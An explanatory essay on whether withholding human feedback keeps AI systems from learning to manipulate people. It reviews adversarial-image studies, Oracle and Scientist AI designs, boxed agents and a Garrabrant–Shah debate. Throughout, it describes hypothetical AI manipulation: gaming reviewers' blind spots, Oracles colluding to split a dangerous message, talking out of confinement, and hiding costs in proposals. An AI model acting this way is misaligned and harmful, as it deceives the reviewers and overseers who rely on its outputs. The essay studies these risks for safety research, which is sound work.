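Veerabadran and colleagues found a weaker effect that persists even when people can look for as long as they like. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, they showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The maximum change to any pixel varied from 2 to 16 steps. Averaged over these limits, people chose the version the networks favoured roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

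In one experiment, with the smallest alterations to the images, people's choices matched the networks' on 52 per cent of trials. The choices of a network that had played no part in making the images matched on 85.3 per cent. Although the search itself needed no human trials, confirming the effect on people takes about 4,900 choices by the usual sample-size formula, compared with about 16 for that network.

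These images influence the answers of people forced to guess at an odd question, such as which of two pictures of an omelette is more like a cat, but the images don't make anyone see a cat. Both teams raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested it.

The type of network also mattered. People were more likely to choose images made with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of a picture and depend more on shape, than images made with an older design. Elsayed and colleagues noticed in an informal check that alterations made with fewer networks looked less like the target animal. An alteration that fools ten networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. Varied listeners help in training persuaders for much the same reason.

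### How many real interactions remain

Someone who searches with simulated people still has to confirm that the method that works best on them also works on real people. The number of real people needed depends on the size of the effect, not on the number of simulated trials. Confirming a 6.2-point preference for a sales pitch takes about 510 independent choices by real people, compared with the 20,480 simulated choices used to train the model.

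Tests on real people can also expose the simulation's flaws, and larger flaws take fewer people to find. With ratings as noisy as those in the UK study, testing about ten people in each group would usually reveal that an output predicted to move opinions by 20 points has no effect. Detecting a one-point error would take about 4,000 people in each group. Developers can therefore remove the flaws that would ruin a search, even if they can't remove small ones.

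After each correction, the search may find another flaw in the simulation. Ten rounds of correction with 100 people each would take 1,000 interactions, but nobody has measured how many rounds a persuader would need before its gains in simulation reliably carried over to real people.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) gives a rough idea of when real data become more useful than a language model's prior. It measures how many real observations an ordinary learning algorithm needs to predict as well as a language model that has seen none for the task. On data from an American household survey, the algorithm needed about 20 observations to match the model at predicting hourly wages and about 600 at predicting home ownership. If responses to persuasion are similar, a few hundred reactions to the right outputs could correct a simulation substantially. They may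 not be similar, because wages and home ownership are facts about people's lives, while a persuader can keep producing messages unlike any that people have responded to before.

A search on simulated people probably needs hundreds to a few thousand real interactions to check and correct it when looking for effects of several points. That estimate excludes the human data used to build the simulated people, such as the 2.9 million responses that Kolluri and colleagues trained on, because those responses came from earlier experiments rather than the search itself.

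## Does withholding human feedback protect people?

How much withholding feedback protects people depends on what information the system already had about them. The four cases differ in whether the system trained on human data and whether outcome signals reach it or its developers afterwards. The table gives the number of human interactions needed to find a strong exploit, one that raises approval from 5 to 50 per cent.

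| Human data in training | Outcome signals | Example | Exploits within reach | Interactions needed to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Chatbot trained on ratings | Nearly every kind | About 1,100 to make a 1-in-100 exploit common |
| Yes | No | Language model used only to predict | Any it can predict, if something makes it search | None |
| No | Yes | Boxed learner rewarded by an operator | Mostly errors that nobody checks | About 15 if exploits are common, 12,000 if they are 1 in 1,000 |
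| No | No | Program that predicts protein structures | Those that arise by chance | None, but nothing makes them more common |

### Human data and outcome signals

A chatbot trained on human ratings can already write manipulative replies, and the training reinforces those that people rate highly. Withholding further ratings may not stop it from finding new ways to manipulate people, because developers can keep training it against a reward model fitted to the earlier ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the risk that the chatbot will then drift towards replies that the reward model overrates.

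Other protections have had mixed results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training models to be truthful requires developers to define truth and can reward subtler deception. Labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived as other people.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose limiting what the system can say. An Oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions, and they assume that a sufficiently intelligent one could talk its way out of confinement. Their low-bandwidth Oracle must choose from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". It may know a lot about people, and its reward can depend on what happens after they read its answer, or even on their subjective opinion of the result. They claim this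 is safe because no answer on the list can get the Oracle released.

Combining short answers can defeat this protection. Suppose a team trusts any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but its question has 1,024 possible answers. The team could ask two Oracles for half of the answer each. It would have judged each of the 32 messages safe individually, but not the 1,024 pairs they can form. If neither Oracle is rewarded until both have answered, each can contribute half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the team to check the first half and settle the first Oracle's reward before asking for the second half.

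A short list also gives no protection against an exploit that is on it. If an Oracle is asked which share will rise most, and investors act on its answer, it can make a share rise by naming it. Testing each of the 32 answers on 12 people would take only 384 interactions, so a system could find a strong exploit on the list without knowing anything about people.

### Human data without outcome signals

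A system that has learned about people can manipulate them without feedback on how well it does. In a trial with 233 participants, Sabour (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared AI agents that had only a hidden objective with agents that also used established psychological tactics. The agents with only the objective could sway people's decisions as effectively as those that also used the tactics. Protecting people from such a system therefore requires giving it no reason to manipulate them.

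*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design of this kind called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, learns from human text and estimates the probability that a statement is true. The developers first rewrite most of that text as records of who said what. For example, "This network is affordable" becomes "the contractor wrote that this network is affordable", so the Predictor has to explain the claim instead of imitating it.

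The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset and never gets a reward for what happens after people read its predictions. *AI Safety* (2026) notes that developers do reward current frontier models for such effects. Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers from choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on how well they did after release. A company that kept the version its customers liked best would break this rule, even if it never used customer ratings in training.

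The safety argument rests on a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some Predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. They set out requirements for preparing the data but don't yet have a finished method, so both claims still rest on argument.

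The bound barely applies to ordinary exploits, because it covers harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, and a single misleading cost table can get a transit network approved. It also doesn't cover misuse. For example, an honest Predictor could estimate how likely an engineer is to approve each of 10,000 layouts, and anyone who then submitted the highest-scoring layout would be using the Predictor for model-based persuasion.

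The other Oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, the counterfactual Oracle, removes people's reactions from the reward in a different way. Usually the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, in what they call an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

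where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the Oracle's answer and *S* is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. People may supply the training data and the events being predicted, but their reactions to an answer never affect its reward. The Oracle therefore has no incentive to manipulate its readers, provided that nobody can tamper with the automatic system.

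Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then make exactly that (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), 75 per cent more than it would otherwise have made. The counterfactual Oracle learned to predict 6, so its error fell to zero when nobody saw its answers but not when investors did.

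This protection makes the Oracle slow to train and less useful. If one answer in 100 is erased, 1,000 lessons take about 100,000 questions. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the model the Oracle uses for planning. *Contest*, a call for good questions to ask such Oracles, points out that people can't have long discussions with them to clarify terms, and that the answers may describe a world nobody lives in. Training may also produce an Oracle that doesn't reason as intended. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that counterfactual Oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but that complete indifference to the effects of a prediction is unlikely to arise by default.

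### Outcome signals without human data

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a theoretical agent that starts without human data but receives plenty of feedback. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent tries to maximise only the reward from the current episode.

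The agent also learns from a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes. It calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while calling on the mentor less and less. The proof assumes that the true description of the agent's surroundings is among those it considers, which makes the agent need far more computing power than any real computer has.

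The claimed protection is that the agent gains nothing by influencing the outside world, since it has already received all its rewards when the door opens. But the agent has to learn this, and it might instead conclude that somebody outside could later change the reward stored in the computer's memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise explanations that need a lot of memory during an episode. They assume that tracking outside events takes extra memory, and prove that a heavy enough penalty will then probably make the agent ignore those events in the long run.

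The operator has no such protection. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give convincing solutions, and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. If the operator rewards each of 100 messages with a whole percentage from 0 to 100, the rewards alone can give the agent up to 666 bits of information in one episode. The agent could find errors that the operator never checks for in about as few interactions as the simulated robot hand needed to learn to fool its judges. An exploit that depends on well-chosen words would take longer to find, though the agent would gradually learn how people write from the operator's replies.

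Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the fault later and try again. They suggest that a team could go back and ask the agent for the best argument that its new proposal will fail. This works if someone finds the fault in time. If the operator approves a transit network with hidden costs, the city may build it, even though the agent had no incentive to affect anything outside the room.

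### Neither human data nor outcome signals

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is close to the remaining case. It learned from molecular structures, and researchers can check its predictions against laboratory measurements. An incorrect prediction might still convince a biologist, but training doesn't reward the program for being convincing.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a more general version called STEM AI. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not modelling anything else. People would supply the problems but no examples of human behaviour. Hubinger argues that a system without complex models of people would be much less able to trick them.

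Hubinger also explains that this could fail if a system that considers only scientific problems builds another model that considers more. Developers would therefore have to control what the system builds as well as what it considers. They would also have to avoid selecting for persuasive answers, since people still decide which answers to use and which versions of the system to keep.

### Independent audits

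In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant explain why a system's work is easier to judge when the system has no information about people. If a program has information about transit but not about engineers, a design that looks good to an engineer probably is good. If it also models engineers, the design may look good because the program optimized for their approval. They compare this with a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes higher scores a less reliable measure of what the student knows.

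For example, suppose that one design in ten is good and engineers approve 90 per cent of good designs. If they also approve 5 per cent of bad designs from a program with no human model, 67 per cent of the designs they approve are good. If a program with a human model gets equally careful engineers to approve 60 per cent of its bad designs, only 14 per cent of approved designs are good.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem. When developers reject a flawed design and debug the program that produced it, they favour programs whose flaws get past the audit. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this outer-loop selection to be weaker than selection inside a system that models people, because it happens less often.

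In the same example, the program without a human model gets a bad design approved 4.5 per cent of the time on a single attempt. If developers discard each rejected design and generate another, for up to ten attempts, the chance that the city adopts a bad design rises to about 26 per cent. The program with a human model gets a bad design approved 54 per cent of the time on its first attempt.

Debugging a rejected design can make a later approval less reliable. If an engineer notices that a bridge is missing from the budget, the developers may fix that error and leave the maintenance costs in the appendix. After several rounds, the remaining flaws will mostly be ones that the engineers don't notice. Discarding rejected designs doesn't have this effect, since each new design is independent of the last.

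### The budget of review decisions

When reviewers choose the best of ten versions, they give the system at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Their choice can make any particular kind of output at most ten times as likely, because one of the ten versions must already have contained it. If one version in a million contains an exploit, the chosen one will contain it at most one time in 100,000. But if one version in ten does, the reviewers will have a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one such version among the ten.

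A thousand yes/no reviews can convey at most 1,000 bits of information. In principle, that is enough to make an output 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, so almost any rare output could become likely. But if developers generate independent designs and stop at the first approval, 1,000 reviews have only 1,001 possible outcomes, including no approval at all. They then convey at most about ten bits and make an exploit at most 1,000 times as likely. The reviews can approach 1,000 bits only if developers or the program use the pattern of verdicts to decide what to try next.

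These figures are upper limits on the information reviewers can pass to the system and don't measure how much manipulation it learns. Most verdicts carry far less than one bit, and much of that information will concern legitimate matters, such as a route that misses the hospital. When an engineer notices the hidden costs and rejects the design, the verdict helps make that exploit rarer.

However, if the system starts with a rich prior, one approval is enough for it to choose a complete persuasive strategy it has already written. Counting only verdicts can also miss most of the feedback. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so 500 words of an engineer's comments could give about 3,000 bits to a developer or a program that can read them.

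### Other sources of knowledge about people

A system can learn about people even if its developers exclude psychology texts and user ratings. Passenger data for a transit network show when residents go to work and how far they will walk to a station. A program that fits these data has a crude model of passengers, but not yet of the engineers who review its designs. Cost tables from earlier proposals would be more dangerous, because their layout may show what previous reviewers wanted to see.

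Scientific data also contain traces of human motives, since people chose what to measure and which results to publish. Kumar and Garrabrant mention research on inferring people's preferences from the state of the world around them. Abstract puzzles reveal more about their designers if the designers meant them to represent human problems.

Bengio and colleagues bar people's reactions to the system's outputs from the current training run but allow developers to record them in a larger dataset for a later one. The next Predictor could then learn how people responded to the last one's predictions. It would have no reward for exploiting that knowledge, but it would have a better model of people.

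None of this necessarily gives a system enough knowledge to manipulate anyone. But it can make exploits less rare among the outputs the system tries, so the system needs fewer attempts to find one.

### Garrabrant and Shah on the cost of avoiding human models

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that keeping an AI system from modeling humans also means giving up human oversight of how it reasons. People can reward a system for a correct result without telling it much about themselves. If they also reward it for reasoning in ways they approve of, the system will probably learn about people to satisfy them. Shah thinks this kind of oversight could make AI much safer.

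In a conversation with Shah, Garrabrant agreed that there was a trade-off, because a system that has to discover how to reason without human guidance may end up with methods that people find alien and hard to follow. But he thought that inspectors might eventually be able to tell a system that thinks only about physics from one that thinks about people at all. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that models people does so to help them or to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that the second distinction is harder to draw.

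How much human information oversight adds also depends on the task. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only about 1 per cent to that in a sales system, which has to model people anyway. He said he had made up the number ten. If the guess is roughly right, withholding such feedback would greatly reduce the human information a physics system receives but barely change the amount a sales system receives. Developers could also inspect a system's reasoning without training on what they find. Rejecting versions after an inspection would still be outer-loop selection, but it might pass on only a few bits of information.

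A second objection is that systems without human models would not be very useful. Shah has argued that it takes a lot of information to pick out the behaviour people want from everything a system could do, and that a system with this information understands people well. Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. They ask how anyone would turn a solution to theorem proving or precise manufacturing into a better future. Hubinger adds that STEM AI could not help align other AI systems with human values, because that work requires thinking about people. Its inventions might also make dangerous AI easier to build.

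One reply is that some very valuable work involves little knowledge of people. Hubinger's examples are protein folding and nanotechnology, which he thinks could bring enormous economic benefits. Shah also supports steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He and Garrabrant disagree mainly about whether such systems could be enough to get the world through the arrival of very powerful AI. Garrabrant gives this a small but significant probability and wants more research on it. Shah thinks an approach that relies on human oversight is far more likely to succeed.

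The hardest objection to answer is that a general reasoner could build a model of humans whenever it needed one. Shah mostly accepts that a system somewhat more capable than people would struggle to deceive them if it knew nothing about them, but he worries more about a far more capable system. If it wanted resources, it would have a reason to study whoever controlled them, and it might learn quickly. Garrabrant replies that he doesn't want to rely on such systems forever. He also considers reasoning about agents in general risky, though less so than reasoning about people, and is unsure whether a powerful system could avoid it.

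A system still needs a source of information. The transit program might work out by reasoning alone that someone reviews its designs, just as Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to infer that a world exists outside its room. Deducing that a tired engineer skips the appendices would be much harder. But if the program can read the internet, it can probably learn this before the first review. So even if a system knows little about people at the end of training, its ignorance protects them only while it lacks access to information about them.

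### What a developer would have to count and limit

A developer who relies on withholding human feedback would first have to measure what the system has learned about people. The developer could have the system predict how reviewers will respond to designs that are new to it, and compare its predictions with those of a simple rule such as "approve everything cheap". Searching the training data would not be enough, because traces of information about people are hard to recognise. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever the system gained new data, new tools or a longer memory.

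The developer would also have to count every human decision that affects later outputs. These include ratings, clicks, and decisions to abandon a version, rewrite instructions after a disappointing trial or fix a bug because a reviewer complained. The developer should count tests on simulated people separately, because the number of human reviews doesn't include them.

A limit on these decisions gives little assurance unless exploits are known to be rare before selection begins. To estimate how rare they are, auditors could thoroughly check a random sample of outputs. If they find no exploits in 300 outputs, they can be 95 per cent confident that the exploit share is below about 1 per cent. Choosing the best of ten outputs could raise the chance of selecting an exploit to as much as 10 per cent. To be equally confident that this chance is below about 1 per cent, auditors would need to check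 about 3,000 outputs and find no exploits.

The auditors must be able to recognise the exploits, so they can't spend just an afternoon on each design and skip the appendices. Their findings must also not influence the design. If the developer fixes the program after an auditor finds a hidden cost, the audit becomes another round of selection, and the estimate has to start again with new outputs.
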